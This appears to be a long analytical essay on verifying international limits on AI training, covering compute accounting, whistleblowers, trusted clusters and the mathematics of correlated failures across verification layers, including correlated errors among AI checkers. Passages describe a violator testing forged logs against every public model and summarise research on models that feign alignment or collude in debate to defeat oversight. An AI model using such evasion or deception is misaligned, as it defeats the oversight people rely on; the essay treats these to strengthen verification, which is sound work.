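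More sensors reduce the error but cost more. A few ordinary meters can measure a whole site, but the analyst then has to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment. Precise readings for every chip may require changes to the servers. Even with good sensors, accounting will leave some computing unexplained, which could be inefficiency or a violation. The method therefore suits agreements that can allow a small undeclared share of computing. Those will probably be early agreements, because the same share will provide more capability each year as chips and algorithms improve.

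Neither re-running nor accounting would reveal a hidden data centre. To check that there isn't one, both device-based layers need another method, such as using inspections and cameras to track random samples of chips from factory to destruction. A server enclosure that disables chips without permission to run could be the backup.

### A simpler check for a limit on training

Some agreements would require the verifier to know less about each job. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, proposed one in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. If an operator says that its data centre only runs inference, the verifier has to make sure that no training happens there, but may not need to identify the model or the data.

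Large-scale training requires fast connections between groups of chips, so Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting those connections. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything outside. The slow link would carry the text that inference requires, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but would not have to read any code. Existing technology would need only minor changes.

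A verifier could also try to recognise training from power use and network activity. MIRI notes that this works much better if the verifier first gets temporary access to sample jobs to learn what harmless activity looks like. Even then, the method is hard to make reliable against someone trying to deceive the verifier. Baker and colleagues class it as a supplement because it might distinguish training from inference but could not distinguish permitted from forbidden training.

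### A secure cluster for the analysis

Re-running a job requires the prover's model, code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. The verifier will not trust a result from the prover's own computers. A separate cluster that each side can secure against the other could address both problems.

In the version Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster, the verifier supplies, guards and operates the computers, so it can rely on the results. To protect its secrets, the prover monitors outgoing connections, checks people for storage devices as they leave, and may surround the machines with a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Harack and colleagues prefer a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and secure together, with neither able to read the data inside. The prover would present data that matched its earlier commitments, and the verifier could keep its tests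 secret.

Choosing the verifier's chips is difficult under either plan. The verifier would prefer the same model of chip as the prover, so that results match. But if companies in the prover's country designed or made that chip, it might contain hidden functions, and examining the complete structure of an advanced chip destroys it. Imitating the chip in software on other hardware would take roughly 10,000 times as much computing, according to one expert interviewed for the RAND paper. It is more practical for the prover to convert its code to run on the verifier's chips, and for the verifier to compare the results from both kinds of chip. The verifier's cluster can be small because it re-runs only samples.

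Scher and Thiergart described mutually trusted computing infrastructure as "a tall order" and said work on it has to start early. In 2025 Harack and colleagues were still calling for a roadmap to a neutral data centre, and Baker and colleagues listed small trusted clusters among the things not yet built. A fault in such a cluster could produce wrong answers about every record it analysed, including the logs from taps and the certificates from chips.

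### What people can reveal

A whistleblower programme gives staff a safe way to report violations. Encrypted messages may not protect people whose government watches their screens, so Baker and colleagues suggest in-person visits. The prover would regularly send the relevant employees to an office that the verifier guards. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. Each employee could read the part of the declaration about their own work, on a screen that neither side's representative could see. An engineer who doesn't know of any violation may still know that a run started in January, not in March as the employer declared.

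The programme relies on many people being involved. The published list of contributors to GPT-4 has 287 names, not counting Microsoft's staff, while Llama 3's has 529 and Gemini's has 1,254. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a violation has a 1 percent chance of reporting it and that they decide independently. The chance of at least one report is then 94 percent if 287 people know and 14 percent if 15 do. But the same fear of punishment may silence them all, which would lower both figures.

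Whistleblowing therefore typically fails when the group involved is small, loyal and closely watched. Such groups could become more common because AI systems are taking over work that once required engineers. Financial rewards may help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023. Rewards also encourage false accusations, so a programme might pay only after someone has independently confirmed the report.

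Interviews can reveal what an employee meant to hide. Inspectors ask questions within an agreed scope, then look for inconsistencies in the answers. Interviews need little preparation and have plenty of precedent, but they fail if the interviewees lie well. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing any because governments could abuse them.

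National intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept communications and break into computer systems without the prover's consent. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from these agencies. For AI, Harack and colleagues expect intelligence to show broadly what a rival is doing, such as how much it invests in chips and power, and sometimes to expose a false declaration. They doubt it can provide reliable, continuing access to the details of every computation in the rival's data centres. Other countries also find it hard to check an agency's claims. If AI companies improve their computer security to protect their models from theft, foreign agencies will find it harder to monitor those companies.

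### How far to rely on whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes as a full layer. Harack and colleagues describe checks based on personnel as "less suitable to serve as an independent load-bearing aspect of an agreement", because they pose security problems and may be unreliable. But they value how quickly states could set up such checks, and think the checks could be politically useful even alone. MIRI's emphasis has varied. Scher and Thiergart thought whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective", while MIRI's later summary says that whistleblower programmes can help provide additional verification.

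This disagreement is partly about what the word "layer" means. A whistleblower programme counts as a layer because staff could in principle report a breach of any claim, even if they rarely do. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of these programmes unclear, and accept that a determined state might evade them by using loyal staff who each know only a little.

The rest probably comes from the kinds of project each group had in mind. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the hard case, a treaty that has to cover secret AI work by armies and intelligence agencies. The RAND paper uses contributor lists from companies that publish their employees' names. A secret military project can select people for loyalty, limit what each person knows and imprison anyone who talks.

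Even a secret data centre needs builders, electricians, chip suppliers and purchasing staff, many of whom would not belong to the inner group. But falsely describing a run inside a military laboratory might involve only a few engineers and officials. It therefore seems reasonable to count whistleblowers as a layer for commercial developers, while for secret state projects a cautious designer would rely on them mainly to help find hidden sites and would use other evidence to check what declared computers were doing.

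### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

Shih and colleagues divide verification differently, into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they present as complementary. If these terms have their ordinary meanings, whistleblower programmes, interviews and inspections belong under oversight. Signed certificates, commitments and re-running belong under proof, because the verifier can test them by calculation. Taps, meters and secure clusters belong under infrastructure. National intelligence fits least well, since Shih and colleagues are looking for arrangements that both countries can accept.

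Under this division, a single layer of the six can use more than one approach. The analog sensor layer, for instance, combines meters with re-running, so it needs both infrastructure and proof. The division also makes it easier to see how the approaches depend on each other. A signed certificate is no more reliable than the security of the chip that produced it, and much of the evidence about that security comes from people.

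Oversight can protect the technical layers as well as back them up. A hardware manufacturing specialist told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally learn of a change to an existing chip design, because it needs several levels of approval and leaves a paper trail. Any of them could report a change that weakened the chip's security.

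## Calculating what several layers miss together

Suppose a regime has three layers, each of which misses 20 percent of violations. If they are conditionally independent, all three miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of violations, or 8 in 1,000. Even a small amount of dependence between the layers makes that rate much higher. The calculations below cover one claim at a time, since a violator can break the claim with the worst checks.

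### Correlation between two layers

The simplest measure of dependence is the correlation between two layers' misses, which *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a paper on panels of AI checkers, defines in the usual way. Write 1 when a layer misses a violation and 0 when it catches it. The correlation, ρ, is the covariance of the two layers' results divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is the probability that both layers miss minus the product of their separate miss probabilities, p₁ and p₂. Rearranging gives:

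P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two layers that each miss 20 percent of violations, the square root is 0.16. A correlation of 0.25 adds 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04 to the joint miss rate, doubling it from the 4 percent expected if the layers were independent to 8 percent. The second layer then misses 40 percent of the violations that the first layer missed, instead of 20 percent.

The same correlation raises the combined miss rate by a larger factor when the individual layers are better. Two independent layers that each miss 1 percent would together miss 0.01 percent. With a correlation of 0.25, they would miss about 0.26 percent, or 26 times as many.

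ρ can be below 1 even when one layer misses everything that the other misses, so it is an easy mistake to read it as the share of misses that two layers have in common. In the opening example, the on-site layer missed 20 percent of violations and the remote layer missed 30 percent. If the remote layer missed everything that the on-site layer missed, it would add no detection, yet ρ would be only about 0.76.

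With three layers, knowing the correlation of every pair is not enough to calculate how many violations all three miss. Suppose each pair has a correlation of 0.25, so that it misses 8 percent of violations together. If every pair misses the same violations, all three layers miss 8 percent. If each pair misses a different 8 percent, the remaining layer always catches them, so nothing gets past all three. A designer needs some idea of why the layers fail together to narrow this range.

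### One cause that defeats every layer

Nuclear safety analysts have the same problem with backup equipment. A plant may have three pumps where one would do, but a flood or a mistake in the maintenance instructions can stop all of them. The beta-factor model is a rough way to allow for this. Analysts assume that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable every component at once, and that the rest strike each component independently. For n layers with the same miss probability p:

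P(all miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If a tenth of each layer's misses have a shared cause, 2 percent of violations get past every layer for that reason. Each layer also has an 18 percent chance of missing for reasons of its own. Together, three layers then miss 0.02 + 0.18³, or about 2.6 percent, which is more than three times the figure for independent layers. A fourth layer lowers this only to about 2.1 percent, and no number of further layers can bring it below 2 percent.

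The designer would do better to look for the shared cause. Halving the share of violations it affects, from 2 percent to 1 percent, would cut the share that all three layers miss to about 1.6 percent. Halving each layer's other misses would only cut it to about 2.1 percent, and seems like much more work.

A shared cause of this size would be hard to notice in the correlation between two layers, which would be only about 0.08. The model is crude, because a real shared cause might disable two layers and spare the third, but a designer who uses it has to state how much the layers have in common.

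### Violations that are hard for every layer

Layers can also fail together without any common breakdown, because some violations are hard for all of them to catch. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) works out the consequences for N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. Eckhardt and Lee imagined a large population of programmers and defined the intensity, θ, as the share of them who would write a program that fails on a given input.

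They assumed that the programmers are a random sample and work entirely separately. On any one input, two programs then fail independently, with probability θ². Across all inputs, however:

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The programs fail independently overall only if every input is equally hard, because only then is the variance zero. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. They compared running the programs to tossing two similar coins under a randomly chosen condition. Each coin lands tails 40 percent of the time under the first condition and 60 percent under the second. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26 percent of the time instead of 25, because a tail on one coin is evidence that the second condition applies.

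The same reasoning works if violations replace inputs and layers replace programs. Suppose half of all violations are easy, so that each layer misses 2 percent of them, and half are hard, so that each layer misses 38 percent. Each layer still misses 20 percent on average. Three layers together miss 0.02³ of the easy violations and 0.38³ of the hard ones, which averages 2.7 percent. But a violator who knows which kind is hard will choose it, and three layers will then miss 5.5 percent, about seven times the 0.8 percent that independent layers would miss.

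The table gives the percentage of violations that get past every layer under each assumption.

| Number of layers | Independent | A tenth of misses have a shared cause | Easy and hard violations, average | Hard violations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 38 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

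With three layers, a shared cause of failure and a mixture of easy and hard violations give almost the same average miss rate, but they call for different remedies. Adding layers of the same quality keeps helping if some violations are simply hard to catch, but soon stops helping if the layers share a cause of failure. A real regime probably has both problems.

Eckhardt and Lee's example shows that even a little variation in difficulty between inputs can make a calculation that assumes independence far too optimistic. They supposed that about 99 percent of inputs cause no program to fail and that even the hardest input causes only 10 percent of programs to fail. A designer who assumed independence would calculate that five versions were enough to get the failure probability of a majority vote below one in a billion, but seventeen would be needed. They invented this distribution because hardly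 any data existed.

A majority vote can also miss more violations than a single layer would. If each layer misses 60 percent of some kind of violation, a majority of three misses 65 percent and a majority of five misses 68 percent. A verifier that acts on any single alarm doesn't have this problem, though it will raise more false alarms.

### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every version came from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that people develop by deliberately different methods. An input that is hard for people using method A may be easy for people using method B, so each method has its own intensity:

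P(both fail) = p_A p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two different methods can miss less together than two independent layers would. Suppose method A misses 2 percent of one kind of violation and 38 percent of another, and method B does the reverse. If the two kinds are equally common, each method misses 20 percent on average. Both methods miss a violation of either kind 0.02 × 0.38 = 0.76 percent of the time, so a violator who knows these rates gains nothing by choosing one kind over the other. Two layers of the same method would miss 7.2 percent on average, and two independent layers would miss 4 percent.

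According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the covariance probably won't be negative in practice, but even then the Eckhardt and Lee result is the worst case. So if two methods are equally good and their difficulty varies equally, mixing them is never worse on average than using one of them twice.

In practice, verifiers need methods that are weak against different violations, and these are harder to find than methods that merely look different. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews look different, but a violation by a small, loyal team would be hard to detect with either. Satellites and whistleblowers may be a better pair for finding hidden sites, since hiding from one can expose a prover to the other.

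### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known experiment on independence. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

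Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other. They had already removed ambiguities from the specification after a similar experiment elsewhere, so an unclear specification was unlikely to explain any shared mistakes. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already run on several million.

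Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 cases in which two or more failed together. Knight and Leveson found 1,255, about ten times as many. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were far worse than that average. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from Irvine failed on all of those cases. The Irvine program failed 936 times in total, so if their failures were independent, the two would fail together about once in three million tests. Other pairs of programs from different universities also failed together, which counts against the idea that students simply repeated what their own teachers taught them.

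About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One such fault arose where programmers had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one forgot one of the two possible arrangements. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Other joint failures came from faults that seemed unrelated. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's account, in which different people can get a hard input wrong for different reasons.

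Using several versions still helped. A single program failed on about 0.07 percent of cases on average, and a group of three failed on about 0.004 percent, a rate roughly seventeen times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been several hundred times lower.

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They blamed a "casual programming process" and classroom programmers, and thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In a UCLA study with six versions, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

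In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also objected to counting identical faults, because programs with different faults can fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence.

A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities also found that the programs did not fail independently, even though its development method was close to the stricter one that the critics said would make failures more independent. One of those critics, John Kelly, took part. Redundancy again helped a good deal, since a single program failed on about 0.6 percent of cases and a group of three on 0.02 percent.

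Evidence from working systems is weaker. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) found no reports of catastrophic software failures in safety-critical systems with diverse versions, but there was too little public data to tell how much diversity had contributed. Airbus used diverse software in its A320 family. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps catch errors in the requirements. A verification designer could face a similar choice, since separate teams cannot easily warn each other about a mistake in the rules they all follow.

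### When AI models do the checking

Several layers may come to depend on AI models, for example to read activity logs or compare network traffic with declared code. If the models make the same errors, layers that otherwise have little in common will share a weakness.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest measurements. Among 71 models tested on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Picking wrong answers at random would give 33 percent. On another set, with 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer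 to almost every question that both got wrong.

More recent results are similar. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different providers when they judged which of two answers was better. The correlation was 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models, so using different providers did not lower it. At a correlation of 0.42, two AI checkers that each missed 20 percent of violations would together miss 10.7 percent, instead of the 4 percent expected if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher correlation in forecasting. The errors of three models, including the now fairly old GPT-4o, had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

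Adding more models of the same kind helps little. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their average opinion is about as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.42, six judges are equivalent to about two independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above 2.4. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* calculated 1.88 for its own six judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on a different task and found that the equivalent number of independent judges levelled off between 2.3 and 3.1.

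A vote among models is often less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the questions were multiple choice, so some of those right answers were probably luck. That makes the figure weaker support for acting whenever any model objects.

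Programmers have also returned to N-version programming now that AI models can write extra versions cheaply, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) applied the basic idea of the Knight and Leveson experiment to 12 models and 224 problems. Majority voting brought less than half the improvement expected if the versions failed independently, and no group of models beat the best single one. Combining different models helped more than changing the programming language, and rewording the prompt made almost no difference.

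A different model is therefore worth having, but coming from another company is poor evidence that a model is different. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that companies train on overlapping public data, build on common base models and use the same tests. It recommends measuring the correlation and repeating the measurement after every model update. Measurement can also find useful combinations. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, adding five open-weight models, which anyone can download, to the six leading ones raised their combined worth from 1.88 to 3.83 independent judges. The open-weight models were less accurate on that test but made different errors, much as Littlewood and Miller would expect.

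Even carefully measured correlations between pairs of checks can underestimate how often the whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed the same 17, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation predicted 2.1 percent, and using a separate correlation for each pair raised the prediction only to 2.3 percent. The excess looks like the shared part of the beta-factor model. However, 17 problems is a small number, and the result held for other mathematics problems but not for other subjects.

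None of these studies tested AI models on forged logs or hidden training runs, so their figures should not be used directly in a calculation about verification. Most of the tasks also were not designed by someone trying to defeat the models. A violator could test a forged record on every publicly available model and submit it only when all of them accepted it, which would probably raise the rate at which all the models miss a forgery together.

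### Shared failures without probabilities

If nobody has measured correlations, a designer can still list the conditions under which each method fails and look for overlaps. Dung and Mai (2025) did this in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* for seven alignment techniques, which are ways of making AI systems behave as people intend. They checked each technique against seven conditions that might defeat it, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that only pretends to share human goals.

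Three techniques that fit easily into current training methods shared almost all their failure conditions. The techniques are training a model on feedback from people, on feedback from another AI model, and on the judgements of a weaker supervisor. All three can fail, for example, if the model pretends to be aligned or if judging an answer is no easier than producing it.

Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, complemented each other better. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model but fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering alters a model's internal activity directly, so collusion doesn't affect it, but a model that learned early on to deceive might trick it. Dung and Mai judge that only one condition would defeat both techniques, which is that a model generalises from its training in a dangerous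 way.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on judgement. Such a table doesn't show how likely each condition is, so two methods that share one failure condition could be less independent than two that share three. It would still be an easy first step for a verification regime, because it would show which pairs of layers most need measuring.

### Why counting mechanisms misleads

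Because there is so little information about shared failures, analysts may count mechanisms instead. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, partly does this. It scores the verification intensity of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables. The number of mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access count most, followed by whether inspections happen automatically and how much of a weapon's life cycle they cover. The other two variables are the independence of the inspectors and provisions for national technical means. The score came out of a research event held in April 2026 by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre.

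START I, a nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, scored highest, at 58.69, and New START scored 56.84. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no agreed verification system, scored 18.82. These scores are reasonable for the researchers' question of whether states design stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. They do not estimate how many violations a regime would miss, and the formula has no term for failures that mechanisms share.

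Suppose one regime has two independent mechanisms that each miss 20 percent of violations, so together they miss 4 percent. A second regime has five mechanisms that also miss 20 percent each, but all five rely on the same list of chips, and errors in the list cause half of their misses. By the beta-factor formula, those five together miss about 10 percent. The second regime would score higher for its number of mechanisms, although it would miss two and a half times as many violations.

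This matters for AI because Wan and colleagues suggest that, as risk grows, the most feasible way to strengthen verification could be to add more mechanisms rather than make them more intrusive. Their political reasoning is plausible, since governments will resist deep access to their systems. But mechanisms that need little access may all depend on the same declaration, so adding more could raise the score while hardly improving detection.

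### How little anyone can estimate for AI

No AI agreement of this kind has a record of caught and missed violations that could be used to estimate ρ, β or the difficulty of different violations. Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", but they describe each layer's strengths and weaknesses in words, not numbers, and much of the technology is still untested, so independence is a design aim that nobody has checked.

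Testing would help, but it takes many tests to show that several layers rarely fail together. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a safety system must handle about 4,600 demands without a failure before anyone can be 99 percent confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. By the same method, a verifier would need to run about 460 mock violations, with at least one layer catching each, to be equally confident that the layers together miss no more than 1 percent. The mock violations would also have to resemble what a real violator would try. Knight and Leveson could run a million tests because a computer did the work, but each test of an inspection regime might take a team several weeks.

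Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the far lower failure rates aircraft require, no experiment could justify assuming independence, and subjective arguments for it were too weak to replace experimental evidence. The problem is less severe for verification, which can tolerate many more misses than a flight control system can, but the arguments for independence are no stronger.

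*Semantic Quorum Assurance* recommends that designers instead be cautious and treat AI checkers from the same model family as highly correlated, up to a correlation of 1, until there is better evidence. For other layers, a designer can try several values of β and see which conclusions hold. Three layers that each miss 20 percent will together miss less than 1 percent only if β is below about 0.011, meaning that no more than about one in ninety of each layer's misses has a shared cause. Anyone who promises a combined miss rate that low should be able to explain why so few misses have a shared cause.

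## Checking that the evidence comes from separate sources

Two findings can come from different offices, in different formats, and still rest on the same observation. An error in that observation makes both wrong. Measured correlations would reveal such overlaps, but nobody has those measurements for an AI agreement, so the verifier has to look for overlaps by tracing each finding to its source.

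### Tracing findings back

The procedure has three steps:

1. Follow each finding back to the first observation, when a person saw something or an instrument recorded it. A report about a report doesn't count.
2. Write down everything the finding passed through on the way, including other agencies, databases and software, and mark every point where two trails meet.
3. Count trails that meet as one source for whatever they share. They can still count separately for the rest.

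Suppose two teams use the same power meter at a data centre. One counts the hours that the chips ran, and the other compares the pattern of power use with what the declared job should produce. The teams interpret the readings separately, but a faulty meter could mislead both. If an inspector tests the meter and finds it accurate, their shared reliance on it matters much less.

American intelligence agencies had three reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger, but all three rested on one set of documents. The agencies could have examined the documents in October 2002 but did not do so for months. The IAEA quickly recognised them as forgeries after receiving copies. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that date was a Friday.

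Trails tend to meet in the same few places:

- One declaration. Several checks may take the number of chips at a site, or their top speed, from the prover's own figures.
- One sensor. The two teams above both depend on the same meter.
- One cryptographic key. Anyone who misuses the key with which a chip designer approves system software could falsify the records of every chip it has sold.
- One informant. The same engineer may talk to an inspector and to a foreign intelligence agency, and each may pass the story on without a name.
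- One analytic model. Teams with separate data may use the same formula to convert power into computing, or the same AI model to read their logs.

Checks that compare their own observations with the same declaration can still be independent, because the declaration is what they are testing. They overlap when they rely on the same unverified part of it, such as a list of chips. A single honest mistake in the declaration can also set off several checks. If a clerk types the wrong start date for a run, for example, the declaration will disagree with the logs, the power readings and the engineers' memories.

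### What double counting does to an estimate

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a violation, or odds of 1 to 9. It receives a report with a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the odds to 5 to 9, or 36 percent. A second, independent report with the same ratio would raise them to 25 to 9, or 74 percent.

If the second report only repeats the first, it would have arrived whether or not there was a violation. Its likelihood ratio, given the first report, is therefore 1, and the probability of a violation stays at 36 percent. A verifier who doesn't realize the second report is a repeat will think a violation is about three times as likely as not.

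Often nobody knows whether the second report repeats the first. Suppose a report of this kind appears in 50 percent of violating cases and 10 percent of complying ones, and there is an even chance that the second author copied the first. Once the first report exists, the second follows 75 percent of the time if there is a violation (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) and 55 percent of the time if there is not (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1). The second report's likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.4, and it raises the probability of a violation from 36 to 43 percent. An even chance of copying removes most of the second report's value, so it is worth some effort to find out whether the second author copied.

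### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies, concluded with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. Earlier assessments had said only that it could have them. The agencies changed their view largely because of reports that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories. The official commission on the intelligence failure found that the estimate relied "almost exclusively" on one man, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

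The source was an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. The National Security Archive (2007), which publishes declassified documents, identified him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. A German intelligence service questioned him and refused to let the Americans do so. It passed his information to the Pentagon's human intelligence service, which distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The Pentagon service considered its role to be passing on information, and left analysts to judge his credibility. The analysts could assess whether his story was technically plausible, but they had no way to find out whether he had seen what he described.

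The estimate attributed the laboratories to multiple sources. There were three besides Curveball, and each had supplied a single report:

- Another asylum seeker said in 2001 that Iraq had transportable production facilities. He took this back in October 2003.
- A man introduced by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, said that Iraq had decided to build mobile laboratories. The Pentagon service announced in May 2002 that he was a fabricator but did not withdraw his report, and analysts were using it again by July.
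- A fourth source described fermentation equipment on trucks and railway cars.

These men may not have been repeating Curveball, but the first two reported through the same Pentagon service as he did. Three of the four sources therefore came through an office that had not tried to check the most important one. By the earlier calculation, four independent sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, would raise a 10 percent probability to 99 percent, while one would raise it to 36 percent.

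The technical support was also weaker than it looked. Satellite images and other records confirmed some of the places that Curveball described. A CIA officer objected that this proved he had been there, not that he knew of any weapons work. A former employee who was lying about the weapons would still have described the buildings correctly, so the match had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Contractors reproduced his laboratory design and reported that "it works". In *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?*, the Federation of American Scientists relayed biological weapons specialist Milton Leitenberg's questions about what this replication had involved. Even a perfect copy would have shown only that Iraq could have built the laboratories.

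Analysts dismissed evidence against the existence of the mobile laboratories. When images of one site showed a wall across the path that the laboratories supposedly used, analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. They also took years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the laboratories were well hidden. But if analysts expect searches to fail whether the laboratories are hidden or do not exist, a failed search is not evidence for either.

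A CIA division chief later said that a German officer had warned him in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. He passed this on but didn't think it very important, because he assumed there was plenty of other reporting. He said he could not imagine that Curveball was "it". McLaughlin (2005), who was the CIA's deputy director at the time, replied that such a warning should have led to a formal notice and the withdrawal of some or all of the reports, but that this had not happened.

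In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the evidence for the laboratories to the UN Security Council. *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, a page on the campaigning website Leading to War, quotes him describing an eyewitness and three other sources who he said confirmed the story. Nobody had told him that one of the four was a known fabricator.

After the invasion, troops found two trailers. Curveball recognised parts in photographs of them as similar to those he had described, so the new evidence depended partly on the old source. The team that searched Iraq for weapons concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen, and it found no mobile biological programme. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004.

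### The test ban's monitoring network

The network that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a better model for designers because its instruments respond to different physical effects. It has 337 stations and laboratories, according to *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security*. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the sea, and infrasound stations record airborne sound too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive gas and particles. *Antineutrino Detectors Remain Impractical for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (2020) notes that airborne radioactivity takes much longer to arrive than the other signals, which travel at the speed of sound.

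North Korea carried out six underground tests between 2006 and 2017, and the four kinds of station contributed very unequally:

- Seismic stations recorded all six. *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021) lists the main parameters that the network's data centre estimated for each.
- Infrasound stations picked up some of the tests, since the ground above a buried explosion pushes on the air.
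- Hydroacoustic stations mainly listen for explosions in the oceans, so they had little to add about tests inside a mountain.
- A radionuclide station in Yellowknife, Canada, found radioactive xenon about two weeks after the 2006 test. No station found any from the 2009 test. One in Takasaki, Japan, found xenon about eight weeks after the test of February 2013. The evidence from the later tests was less clear.

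More seismic stations would not have made up for the missing xenon. Seismic instruments are sensitive, and *Applied Antineutrino Physics 2018 Proceedings* (2019) puts the network's detection threshold at 0.5 kilotons (500 tons of TNT) or lower. But a chemical explosion of the same size and design would produce much the same waves as a nuclear one. Recordings from 50 stations would therefore be strong evidence of an explosion but almost no evidence that it was nuclear, and on that second question they would count as one weak source.

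*Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009) notes that only radionuclide stations detect an inherently nuclear signal, and only if gas escapes from the ground. It also warns that a small secret test could go unnoticed among an estimated thousand ambiguous earthquake signals a year. *Sensitivity of seismically cued antineutrino detectors to nuclear explosions* (2017) explains that a radionuclide finding can help rule out both an earthquake and a chemical explosion. Outsiders had no such finding in 2009, so they had to rely on the size of the explosion and on an announcement by North Korea's government, which had reason to exaggerate its abilities.

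The radionuclide analysis relies on the seismic evidence at one step. Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so to link the gas to a test, analysts use weather records to calculate where it could have come from and compare the result with the time and place found from the seismic data. The xenon is therefore separate evidence that a nuclear reaction took place, but it is not fully separate evidence of where the reaction happened.

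Human review can also be less independent than it seems. The data centre normally accepts an event only if at least three primary seismic stations detect it, partly because two-station events around North Korea are often related to mining. Its automatic system missed one small event at the test site. Analysts later confirmed the event, but software that compares new signals with those from earlier explosions had flagged it first, so their review was a useful check on the software rather than a separate detection.

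### Where the six AI layers get their evidence

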